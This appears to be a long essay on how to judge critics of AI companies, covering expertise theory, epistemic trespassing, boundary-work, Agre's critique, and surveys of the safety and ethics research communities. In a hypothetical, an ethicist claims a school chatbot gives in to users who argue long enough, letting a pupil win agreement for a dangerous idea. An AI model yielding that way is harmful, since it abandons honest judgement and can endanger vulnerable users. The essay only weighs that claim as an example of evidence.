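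An engineer can fairly dismiss a demand that Anthropic, on its own and this year, meet the strictest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND. That standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, and Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that meeting it is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But a critic who says that Anthropic should stop building more dangerous models until it can protect them is asking for something the company can do. Under the original pledge, failing to put adequate safeguards in place was the reason to pause, so the difficulty of building them can't by itself excuse dropping the pledge, and Anthropic's case for dropping it has to rest on what its competitors would do.

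Critics also make mistakes about conduct that have nothing to do with technology. A critic who writes that Anthropic broke its promise to pause is wrong on the published record, because the company withdrew the promise first. By its own account, it had not yet reached the higher levels where it expected the promise to be hardest to keep. The policy's wording and dates are enough to correct the mistake. Saying that Anthropic withdrew the promise is still a serious charge, and the critic can make it without knowing how the company trains a model.

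Metcalf and colleagues found that people in the industry often use technical merit to dismiss regulation, and that members of government who get fine details wrong are easy targets. A senator who can't explain reinforcement learning can still read a one-page accord and notice that it doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor. If the company thinks the senator has misjudged its auditor, it can publish the auditor's terms of engagement and findings.

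## Weigh the critic's expertise when you cannot check the claims

Suppose a head teacher is deciding whether pupils may use a chatbot. A university ethicist writes that the chatbot gives in to people who argue with it for long enough, so a pupil with a dangerous idea can get it to agree. A researcher at the company replies that new training has fixed this. The head teacher can try a few conversations herself, but she would probably miss a fault that appears in one long conversation out of thousands, so she has to decide how much to believe the ethicist and the researcher.

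### Talking about the work and doing it

The head can't judge from job titles how much either person knows about this fault, since critics outside the companies often have technical training. She needs to know what sort of expertise the claim calls for. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes kinds of expertise by drawing on the two sociologists' own experience of studying scientists. A sociologist usually starts with no expertise in the science and may later gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse what they do. Sociologists much more rarely gain contributory expertise, the ability to add to the science.

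Harry Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent more than 30 years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. But according to *Physics World*, he had never studied physics beyond A-level, the exams English pupils take at 18. An expert set seven questions, such as whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from all over the sky. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered them, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. *Nature* reported the result in July 2006. Seven judges were unsure and two mistook Collins for the physicist, according to UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006).

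The two votes for Collins mean little, because two judges tossing coins would both have picked him one time in four. The seven judges who couldn't decide are better evidence, but seven written questions may miss differences that a longer examination would reveal. The test also measured only how well he could discuss physics. According to a review in American Scientist, he couldn't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics. His success after three decades shows that an outsider can learn to talk like a specialist, but one case can't show that outsiders usually do. Today someone could draft such answers with a chatbot, so fluent writing is weaker evidence of expertise than it was in 2006.

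Still, the result counts against an engineer who says that only people who have trained a model can judge a training method. In an interview for Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins said that many scientists have interactional expertise in one another's work, because science wouldn't work without it. This presumably holds for AI companies too. Someone who builds data pipelines may never have fitted a reward model, but colleagues still expect her to follow a discussion of one. An ethicist who has spent years talking to such engineers may be able to follow it too.

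This has limits. Collins and Evans think specialists in a narrow field are the best judges of what is true within it, so if the dispute were only about how a training method behaves, the head should normally favour the person who uses it. But they also hold that scientists have no special authority outside their specialisms, so a researcher who designs AI chips counts as an ordinary citizen on the question of how a chatbot affects teenagers.

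Contributory expertise also doesn't require a degree. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. The local sheep farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there, and in some respects knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers didn't need to learn the scientists' language for their knowledge to be useful, because the scientists could have learned enough of the farmers' language. A school counsellor who knows how pupils talk about dangerous ideas is in a similar position, and engineers can ask her what to test for without first teaching her about reward models.

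### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified people judge them (including the credentials they have been given), their interests and biases, and their track records.

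The head may be unable to judge the arguments, but she can see whether each person answers the other. If the ethicist produces transcripts of long conversations in which the chatbot gave in, and the researcher cites only tests of short ones, the ethicist is doing better in the exchange. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Silence can also mislead, because the researcher may have good results that the company won't let her publish.

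Suppose forty of the researcher's colleagues then sign a letter supporting her. How much this should move the head depends on how they came to agree. Write F for "the problem is fixed", R for "the researcher says so" and C for "a colleague agrees with her". The head's odds on F should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(R | F) / P(R | not F) × P(C | R and F) / P(C | R and not F)

Say the head starts at even odds that the problem is fixed. She thinks the researcher would announce a fix 80% of the time if it were fixed and 40% if it weren't. The announcement doubles the odds, which brings her to 67%. If a colleague of similar reliability tested the chatbot independently and agreed, the odds would double again, to 80%. But suppose the colleague only read the researcher's summary and would have agreed 90% of the time whether or not it was true. That agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9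 / 0.9, or 1, so the head should stay at 67%, even with forty such signatures.

Goldman calls such a colleague a non-discriminating reflector. The colleague needn't be a blind follower. Someone who agreed only 40% of the time would add just as little if that rate were the same whether the researcher was right or wrong. A colleague who checked the researcher's work critically would add something. If he would agree 90% of the time when the problem was fixed and 60% when it wasn't, his agreement should raise the head's confidence in the fix to 75%. Insiders can also make the same mistake even when they each check. If all forty ran the same internal test and it left out long conversations, they would all have missed the fault.

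The same arithmetic applies to forty ethicists who sign an open letter after reading one article, and may apply to the people who confirmed Hao's water figure for Cerrillos. The head should therefore ask the signatories what they checked.

Credentials are partly another form of agreement, because examiners award a doctorate to someone who has mastered what they consider fundamental. A doctorate is therefore only as good as the examiners' field. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that much of the mental health profession had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that the researcher understands the training. Neither that doctorate nor the ethicist's chair in philosophy is much evidence that its holder knows how a troubled pupil will respond to the chatbot over several months. The most relevant credential here may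 belong to a third person, such as an academic who studies how chatbots behave in long conversations.

The researcher's interests are easier to see. She has a salary and perhaps shares that depend on the product. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a reason to discount company research, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from bias, since companies may have mostly sponsored studies of their more promising drugs. The ethicist may have interests too, such as a book to sell or a reputation as a critic. An interest shared by a whole field is harder for a novice to notice, because the people she would ask share it too. Both AI safety and AI ethics, for example, attract more money when the dangers they study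 seem serious.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day could see whether the astronomers were right. The head can similarly look for earlier claims that can now be checked. Perhaps the researcher announced a similar fix last year and users broke it within a week, or the ethicist predicted an epidemic of cheating that never came. But most people have made few predictions precise enough to check, and admirers tend to remember the successful ones. Success on one question also may not carry over to another. Herbert Simon had already helped found AI research when he made his badly wrong prediction about when a computer would become chess champion.

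Some philosophers object that applying these criteria well takes expertise, since a novice may not know which credential is relevant or which rebuttal succeeded. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that expert opinion deserves much weight, because experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. His point is stronger for forecasts than for settled facts. An engineer may be as overconfident as anyone about next year's models and still know whether last year's models stored conversations in their weights. Someone who cannot check the claims should therefore draw modest conclusions, but can still do better than choosing at random.

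### Trespassing in both directions

The ethicist's claim combines a view about training with a view about what schools owe their pupils, and few people are expert in both. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. One example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Whether this chatbot should be in schools is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, because answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Trespassing is easy to miss when people answer such questions.

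He considers three defences that trespassers might offer, which are that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, that their own evidence settles the matter, and that their skills transfer. He thinks each can succeed but rarely does. Astrology, for instance, has nothing to contribute, but people dismiss fields they know little about far too easily. If one side's evidence were conclusive, it would be odd for informed people to keep arguing.

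He bases his case against transfer on psychology. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adapted quickly when a submerged target moved to a new depth, so skills can transfer between similar tasks. Skills transfer less reliably between dissimilar tasks, and people sometimes apply a familiar method where it makes no sense. Experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one child explained that he only had to add.

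An ethicist goes beyond her expertise when she argues from the concept of sincerity that a neural network must behave in a certain way. A clear concept isn't enough to show this, because the behaviour depends on data and training she hasn't examined. An engineer goes beyond his when he answers "whose values should the chatbot follow?" with the average rating. Even an accurate average doesn't answer that question unless he also argues that the majority should decide.

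Ballantyne recommends that trespassers either learn the other field or become less confident. They can also work with someone who knows it, and he suggests that perhaps we should "never trespass alone". Another remedy, which takes little effort, is to make the claim conditional. The ethicist can write, "If the chatbot gives in under pressure, schools shouldn't let pupils use it unsupervised." She can defend that conditional within her own field and leave it to people who can test the chatbot to find out whether it gives in. An engineer can say, "If the school wants no more than one such failure in ten thousand conversations, we can't yet promise it," and let the school set the standard.

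Accusing people of trespassing can become a way to silence them. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This matters for AI because a company could describe every decision about its product as technical. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking specialists' opinions and the state of their debates very seriously. Trespassing is a reason to have less confidence in a judgement, but it doesn't prove the judgement false.

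### Whether anyone is a moral expert

The engineer might reply that he can't trespass on ethics because nobody is an expert in it. The philosopher C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Peter Singer disagreed in his 1972 article *Moral Experts*. He argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without those advantages.

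Disagreement among philosophers is the main evidence against Singer. Leading specialists hold contradictory theories of what makes an action right, so many of them must be wrong. A novice can't use track records to find out which, because no public event settles a moral question the way an eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction. Training may not remove bias, either. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people read moral puzzles affected the judgements of philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as other people's.

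These are good reasons not to accept "it is wrong" on an ethicist's word, but weaker reasons to ignore what she knows. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, the ones its members mainly want to answer, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and arguments. Someone who knows the answers to the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense, even if her own view on the primary questions turns out to be wrong. An ethicist can be an expert in this sense even if no one has settled ethics. She is more likely than an engineer to know which objections an argument has faced and which distinctions it misses, and the head can judge the objections for herself once she hears them.

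If there are no moral experts even in this weak sense, neither the engineer nor his company's ethics board has moral expertise. He could then no longer dismiss a critic's moral claim because the critic lacked expertise, and would have to answer the claim itself.

### The Courtier's Reply

When the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins attacked belief in God in his 2006 book *The God Delusion*, critics complained that he hadn't read enough theology. Another biologist, P. Z. Myers, answered that December with a parody, the Courtier's Reply. In it, a courtier scolds Dawkins for calling the emperor naked without having studied Count Roderigo of Seville on the exquisite leathers of the emperor's boots. Myers thought that telling a critic to study more could be an evasion, because no amount of scholarship about the boots would show that they existed.

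Ballantyne uses Dawkins as an example of a trespasser, and experts in the philosophy of religion, including atheists, have accused Dawkins of attacking straw men. Myers and Ballantyne therefore judge the same behaviour in opposite ways. Myers's parody is in effect the defence that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which works only if the field really has nothing to contribute. According to the blog post *The Courtier's Reply* (2011), whether it does depends on which parts of religious belief the atheist's argument relies on. Someone who argues that there is no evidence for any god can skip disputes about the exact nature of the Trinity, but someone who claims to have refuted every argument for God's existence needs to have read them.

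Asking a critic to study more is therefore fair only if the unread material would change the critic's argument. The campaigner who was wrong about weights didn't need to study training before objecting to the sale of a companion chatbot to minors, but would have needed to before demanding that the company destroy the model. Critics who say that researchers ignore a problem, or that nobody has an answer to it, also need to read the literature, because they can't otherwise know whether that is true.

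Ethicists can also behave like the courtier. Suppose an engineer says that a company can't wrong its users because they freely chose the product, and an ethicist tells him to come back when he has read Kant. She would do better to describe a shopkeeper who charges a stranded traveller a thousand dollars for water. The traveller freely chooses to pay, but many people think the shopkeeper wrongs him. This example gives the engineer a reason to read about exploitation if he wants to keep his argument.

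When an expert tells a critic to study the technical material first, a lay reader can ask the expert which finding the critic is missing and which premise it would change. The answer usually takes a few sentences. Northpointe told its critics that predictive modelling required a solid understanding of its techniques, but its best argument, about base rates, fits on a page. Some mathematics is harder to summarize, so failing to answer quickly doesn't prove evasion. But an expert who can't say even roughly what the critic would learn hasn't given the critic a reason to study it.

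### Signs of a serious critic

A reader short of time can judge how much attention a critic deserves partly by whether the critic states the opposing view in terms its holders would accept, as serious critics do. The ethicist might write that the company trains the chatbot to resist pressure and has evidence that this works in short conversations, and then explain why she doubts that it works in long ones. A critic who can do this has probably read what the company says. But informed people sometimes misstate the opposing view too. Amodei knows far more about training than most critics, yet Yudkowsky says that Amodei misstated the argument he was rejecting.

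Critics with relevant expertise name the system and the date, as in "In September I tested the version offered to schools." The company can check that claim, unlike "AI always gives in." But a precise claim can still be wrong, and ordinary users often can't tell which version they were using.

Reliable critics correct their errors where readers will see the correction, as Hao did with her water figure. A critic who has published no corrections may have made few mistakes or may never admit them. Engineers should not punish critics for correcting themselves, or critics will learn to keep quiet about their mistakes.

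They also say what would change their mind. The ethicist could promise to withdraw her warning if independent testers ran ten thousand long conversations and the chatbot gave in less often than a human tutor would. A purely moral claim may have no such test, but she can still say what argument or example would persuade her. The head should write the condition down, because people can set one that nobody could meet, or abandon a reasonable one once someone has met it.

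The head should look for the same signs in the researcher's reply. These signs are easy to imitate and don't show that a claim is true. A company's press office can summarise its critics generously, date every statement and promise to listen to new evidence. A parent whose child has come to harm may write an angry letter that does none of this. She may be wrong about how the chatbot works and still have the transcript the head needs to see.

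## Look for other reasons behind the dismissal

Suppose the company's engineers read the parent's letter and dismiss it. They may have checked the transcript and found that she misunderstood it. Or they may have ignored the letter because it contains no measurements, or because their managers reward them for shipping the next version. If they would have dismissed it whether it was right or wrong, the head teacher learns nothing from the dismissal and should go back to her earlier view.

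She should not conclude that the parent is right, though. If the engineers also give a reason, she has to judge it separately. Amazon had an obvious interest in discrediting the audit of its face software, but its distinction between face analysis and face recognition was sound.

### Boundary-work

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary-work for how scientists describe their work to set it apart from other activities and to gain or protect authority, money or independence. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall told clergymen that science was useful and tested its claims against facts, but when he compared scientists with engineers and mechanics, he said that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall chose between them depending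 on which rival he faced.

People who build AI can also change their reasons for dismissing criticism depending on who the critic is. An engineer might tell an ethicist that only working systems count, and tell a legislator that the science is too young for rules. He could be right both times, but someone who hears both remarks should ask him what kind of criticism he would accept.

Gieryn also examined the dispute over phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, anatomists and philosophers denied that it was a science, and its leading advocate, George Combe, failed to win the university's chair of logic. His opponents had positions and reputations to protect, but they were also right to reject phrenology, because it was false.

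Boundary-work can also accompany a good argument. The founders of Mechanize did much what Tyndall had done when they called Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science, but they also made a point about gradient descent that anyone can check. Engineers are not the only people who do boundary-work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes disputes between the AI safety and AI ethics communities over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics and which conferences confer status.

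### Philip Agre learns to hear criticism

Sometimes engineers dismiss a criticism because they can't make sense of it. Philip Agre took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In 1997 he published an account of why criticisms he by then found obvious had once been almost unintelligible to him. He had started out as a gifted mathematician who knew little else. He tried to read books of philosophy and sociology as specifications for a machine, so they made no sense to him.

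He had learned this habit from his field. In AI, a result was a program that ran, and an idea was a way of building one. Researchers told anyone who disliked their account of reasoning to write a better program, and they thought anyone who objected to formal accounts altogether simply preferred vagueness. Agre admitted they had grounds for this attitude. A vague idea can't make a program run, and their programs gave precise accounts of things earlier thinkers had described only loosely.

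His best example of a criticism that researchers couldn't take in concerns the word "planning". In the strict sense, a plan was a structure in the computer's memory, much like a program, that the machine carried out step by step. In the loose sense, planning was whatever gave behaviour its order. Suppose a critic said that people washing dishes don't follow a plan, because they mostly deal with whatever is in front of them. She would be denying the strict theory, but researchers would take her to be denying that dishwashing had any order at all, which is absurd. If she then built a program that worked without plans in the strict sense, they could say that it planned in the loose sense and that she had done nothing new. So it was less fair than it sounded to tell her to prove her point by building something.

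"Alignment" can cause the same confusion today. When an ethicist says that an aligned chatbot may still wrong people, she probably means a chatbot that does what its developers intended. An engineer who uses "aligned" to mean good for people will think she has contradicted herself. Either of them can quickly clear this up by asking what the other means.

Agre also noticed researchers changing the subject when challenged. They made claims about knowledge, learning or language, and if a critic said that people don't learn that way, they answered that they were only building systems. Then they went back to comparing the systems with people. An engineer may say that a program's usefulness is all that matters, but then he can't also cite the program as evidence about the human mind.

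Agre changed with the help of notebooks he filled with detailed descriptions of everyday chores, which he found didn't fit the field's concepts. He also sought out critics of AI, including Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and began to learn the language of the books they recommended instead of translating it into mechanisms. He then made the opposite mistake by explaining AI's faults to his colleagues in the vocabulary of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, which he later thought had caused a good deal of ill will. An engineer who dismissed Agre in those years may have been reacting to criticism that Agre had made needlessly hard to follow.

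Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, also tried to win the argument by building a program, Pengi, that played a video game by responding to each situation as it arose. Researchers cited it widely, though Agre thought this was partly because the American military had become interested in autonomous robots. He later concluded that Pengi hadn't broken with the old methods as cleanly as they had hoped, because it still had an overhead view of its world, as earlier programs did. Colleagues who had said it was nothing radically new were therefore partly right.

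This is one man's memory of one laboratory, written after he left. It shows how a clever and well-meaning person can fail to understand a criticism, but it can't show how often that happens. He didn't present his former colleagues as fools or conspirators. A foundation that supported military research paid him for years, and he spent much of that time reading philosophy and literary theory.

The demand to build something better is harder to meet now than in the 1980s. A student could write Pengi, but training a rival to the leading language models costs more than any student can afford. If engineers listened only to people who had trained one, they would hear from almost nobody outside a few companies.

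### Critical technical practice

Agre's remedy was what he called critical technical practice, in which researchers keep building systems while examining the assumptions behind them. A researcher who thinks a project relies on a mistaken idea about people should work out what would go wrong with the system if she were right, and look for that failure. If she finds it, the builders have a reason to rethink the idea, though one failure doesn't discredit the whole field. If she doesn't, she can ask, as Agre suggested, whether vague wording or the design of the experiments has hidden it. She should also consider that she may have been wrong, because otherwise no result could count against her.

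Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on preference training is a good recent example, although they didn't use Agre's term. They questioned one of the method's assumptions and then built reward models that don't rely on it. An engineer can use that result without accepting any particular philosophy.

Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, reassesses Agre's proposal for a critical technical practice, drawing on his experience of both technical and critical work. He spent 12 years as a software developer with the title of AI engineer and is now a professor at Cambridge. He says people often read the proposal as a call for engineers to accept guidance from the humanities, but in his experience the deeper divide is between people who make things and people who criticise them. If so, a company won't get its engineers to listen to criticism just by hiring philosophers, because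 the engineers may still see them as critics and ignore them.

Blackwell doubts that one person can be maker and critic at once, especially in a field that changes as quickly as AI. He reports that researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers, have widely adopted Agre's idea, but concedes that "we may not have reformed AI research". His own career suggests that people can at least do the two jobs in turn. He took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience because his AI products suffered more from a poor understanding of their users than from a lack of technical invention. His experience also gives engineers a practical reason to listen to people who don't build systems.

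Agre valued building AI, but he also wanted the field to publish good criticism that came without a new program. Blackwell goes further than Agre did when he writes that Agre thought philosophers could contribute little to AI unless they were building it. Blackwell's version would let an engineer dismiss nearly all outside critics without reading them.

### When only some evidence counts

People who raise ethical concerns about their own company's products face a similar test. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists on four continents between early 2021 and late 2023, 57 of them men. Many worked for companies, and others were academics, activists or open-source contributors. Some described ethics reviews as paperwork that kept them from their real work. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the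 steps for releasing a product, and her colleagues left those steps to her from then on.

The steps often included a model card, a short document describing what a model is for, how well it performs and where it may fail. One engineer disliked filling in the card because somebody else might answer its questions differently. His team wrote software to test the model and fill in much of the card automatically. Widder argues that ethics work gains legitimacy by coming to resemble engineering in this way. The engineer's worry was reasonable for questions such as how often the model makes mistakes, where two careful people should get the same answer. But if the question is whether an employer should use the model to reject job applicants, differing answers may reveal a real disagreement that a calculated score would hide.

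Another participant, a woman of colour, worked on a virtual-reality product that gave every user white hands. She asked her company to offer other skin colours and to let people use the product with one hand. A well-known rival already offered both, so her requests were possible. She cited research on why diversity brings customers back and described seeing white hands where her own should have been. Her colleagues said nobody had asked for the changes, and the company eventually made the hands grey.

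She helped build the product, so her colleagues could hardly say that she didn't understand it. They may have had more urgent work, and we have only her account. But "nobody asked for it" was true only if they counted just customers. Her experience proved that the hands were wrong for her, but it was weaker evidence of how many customers would care. The company could have found that out by asking them.

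Widder concludes that as companies base ethics work on measurement, they leave less room for what people know from their own lives. The virtual-reality case supports this only in part, because the woman also cited published research, without success. The company's attention to paying customers explains the outcome at least as well as a preference for numbers.

A man who made deepfakes, realistic fake videos of people, told Widder that he wanted an "objective" conversation about their benefits and disadvantages. He accepted that about 90% of them were pornography. He then discounted that figure, the most relevant one he had, by saying that nobody knew how many users were making the pornography and that those fakes weren't as good as his professional colleagues' work. The quality of the fakes has little bearing on the objection that they show people in pornography without their consent.

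Widder found participants partly through people he had already interviewed and didn't ask them all the same questions, so his study can't show how common such episodes are. He also didn't compare how companies respond to the same complaint with and without numbers. He acknowledges that his activism against surveillance influenced his interpretation. But he proposes only that people who measure things state clearly what their measurements leave out, which most engineers could accept.

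### How technical researchers rate studies of people

Unlike interviews such as Widder's, a survey can show how widespread a preference is. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Thirty-two of those surveyed did technical work, such as training and testing models, and 26 were sociotechnical researchers, who study how AI and people affect each other. The rest worked on governance or philosophy.

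The participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how useful various methods would be for understanding and addressing four risks. Some methods involved studying people, such as following programmers over time to see whether their skills declined, while others did not, such as running an automated benchmark (a standard set of tests for a model). For each participant, Bo and colleagues subtracted the rating for methods that didn't involve studying people from the rating for those that did. The difference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers than among sociotechnical ones (β = -0.32, p = .017). If the two groups held the same view, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 60.

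A group can have a weaker preference for studies of people than another group does and still prefer them. Under the usual interpretation, the published estimates imply the differences below, where a positive number means that the group rated studies of people as more useful.

| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | 0.74 | 0.42 |
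| Human extinction | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Loss of less common languages | 0.03 | −0.29 |

By these estimates, technical researchers favoured studying people for the harm that participants considered both serious and current. They favoured the alternatives only for the loss of languages. The estimates assume that the two groups differ by the same amount on every risk. The ratings also depend on the methods offered. For extinction, one option was to interview teams whose powerful AI systems had behaved in worrying ways. Someone could doubt the value of those interviews without doubting research on people in general.

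Participants also rated how much various obstacles had stopped them from doing such research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Technical researchers rated lack of time 2.7 and uncertainty about the methods 1.9. They rated concern about whether the studies were robust or useful only 1.1, the same as sociotechnical researchers did. Cost was also an obstacle. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people that would have cost $300,000.

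Some interviewees had sound methodological reasons for caution. They said some trials had poor controls, researchers measured "trust in AI" badly, and companies update models too often to test every version on people. Other reasons were weaker. One technical researcher thought interviews might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another, who worked on theory, was worried about her status in the group rather than the quality of the evidence. She feared that if she studied people, colleagues would think she was doing "woman" research.

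Technical researchers also criticised their own side's methods. Several said that benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to. One industry researcher complained of an "obsession with a single metric". When an outside critic says the same, an engineer can't fairly attribute it to ignorance, because insiders already believe it.

Technical researchers reported collaborating across research areas less than the other participants did, which gives them fewer chances to learn unfamiliar methods. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at a conference meant to bring the fields together, and only seven of the 93 participants worked in industry. People who volunteered for interviews probably already liked research on people, so Bo and colleagues argue that the true gap must be larger, which is plausible but untested. They all do research on people and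 recommend more funding for it, so they also have an interest in the conclusion.

### Silence between safety and ethics

Researchers can also ignore a criticism by never mentioning it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. A language model read nearly all of them in full and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other community's positions and one for how far it combined the two communities' concerns. 95.4% scored below 3 on both, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted as disengaged.

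They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper on whether a robot's vision fails in fog would count as disengaged for not discussing fairness, even though it had no reason to. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other community. This silence may be a missed opportunity, but it isn't dismissal, because people can't dismiss a criticism they haven't encountered.

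Open confrontation occurred in 26 ethics papers (1.48%) and 6 safety papers (0.34%). The category includes reasoned objections, such as one ethics paper's argument that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that the systems in use often lack. That objection engages with the safety researchers' argument instead of dismissing it. The comparison may also make the safety community look less confrontational than it is, since the collection leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where its members do much of their arguing.

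Only 32 papers were classed as confrontational, so a few errors would change the result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, including 100 that the model had marked as disengaged. If the model had overlooked a confrontation in one of every hundred disengaged papers, there would be about 34 more confrontational papers, and a sample of 100 could easily miss an error that rare. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

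Researchers who engaged with the other community rarely denied that its worries were real. A second language model recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the 163 papers that weren't disengaged. About 71% of these positions were endorsements, 26% were acceptances with conditions, and 1.4% were rejections. Nobody checked these labels independently, but they suggest that the two communities argue mostly about priorities and conditions.

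Co-authorship follows a similar pattern. The finding that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community comes from conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and covers only authors with at least two such papers. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own community. The overall figure is higher than either because each collaboration between the two communities lowers both of their shares but counts only once in the total. For every such collaboration, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 out of every 5.9 collaborations stayed within one community.

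Researchers write papers with nearby colleagues who know the same methods, and they may read the other community's work without ever collaborating on it. Even if they picked partners at random from two communities of similar size, about half of their collaborations would stay within their own community. The few links between the communities are fragile, since 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of them.

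None of these figures measures how often engineers dismiss outside critics. People can work on either safety or ethics from inside or outside an AI company. Gebru and Mitchell worked on ethics inside Google, while Yudkowsky writes about safety from outside the companies. Citing the 95.4% as proof that AI companies ignore their critics therefore misreads the study.

### Critics have habits and interests too

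By these measures, ethics researchers are almost as insular as safety researchers, and they mention the other community less often. One sociotechnical researcher told Bo and colleagues that social scientists should approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation. Critics who write only for each other can come to share a mistake that none of them notices, as engineers can. They can also keep repeating outdated technical claims. In October 2025 Blackwell called large language models "purely imitative" at a technical level, although by then developers were also training them with rewards for correct solutions.

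Critics can also benefit from raising alarm. A campaign group may raise more money from a frightening forecast than from a cautious one, and a newspaper will give more space to five cars' worth of emissions than to an estimate with a wide range. Critics who have become known for one warning have something to lose by saying the problem has shrunk. A reader can ask whether the critic has ever reported good news about AI when the evidence supported it.

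Some critics also depend on the companies' own exaggerations. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the name "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boast and turns it into a warning. In 2023, as Blackwell recounts, Elon Musk told the British prime minister that AI was a "magic genie" that would end the need for work. A critic who quotes Musk to show that AI will put everyone out of work is relying on a man who sells AI. The forecast might still come true, but she needs evidence from someone with less to gain, such as economists who have measured what happens to jobs when firms adopt AI. An engineer who calls her forecast ignorant should also say whether his own employer makes the same forecast to investors.

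Critics can misuse the idea of boundary-work, too. A critic who has learned to look for status and money behind a dismissal can explain away every reply instead of answering it. She would then be dismissing the engineers' argument because of who made it. Google had good reason to want a lower figure for the emissions of its architecture search, but the original figure was still far too high.
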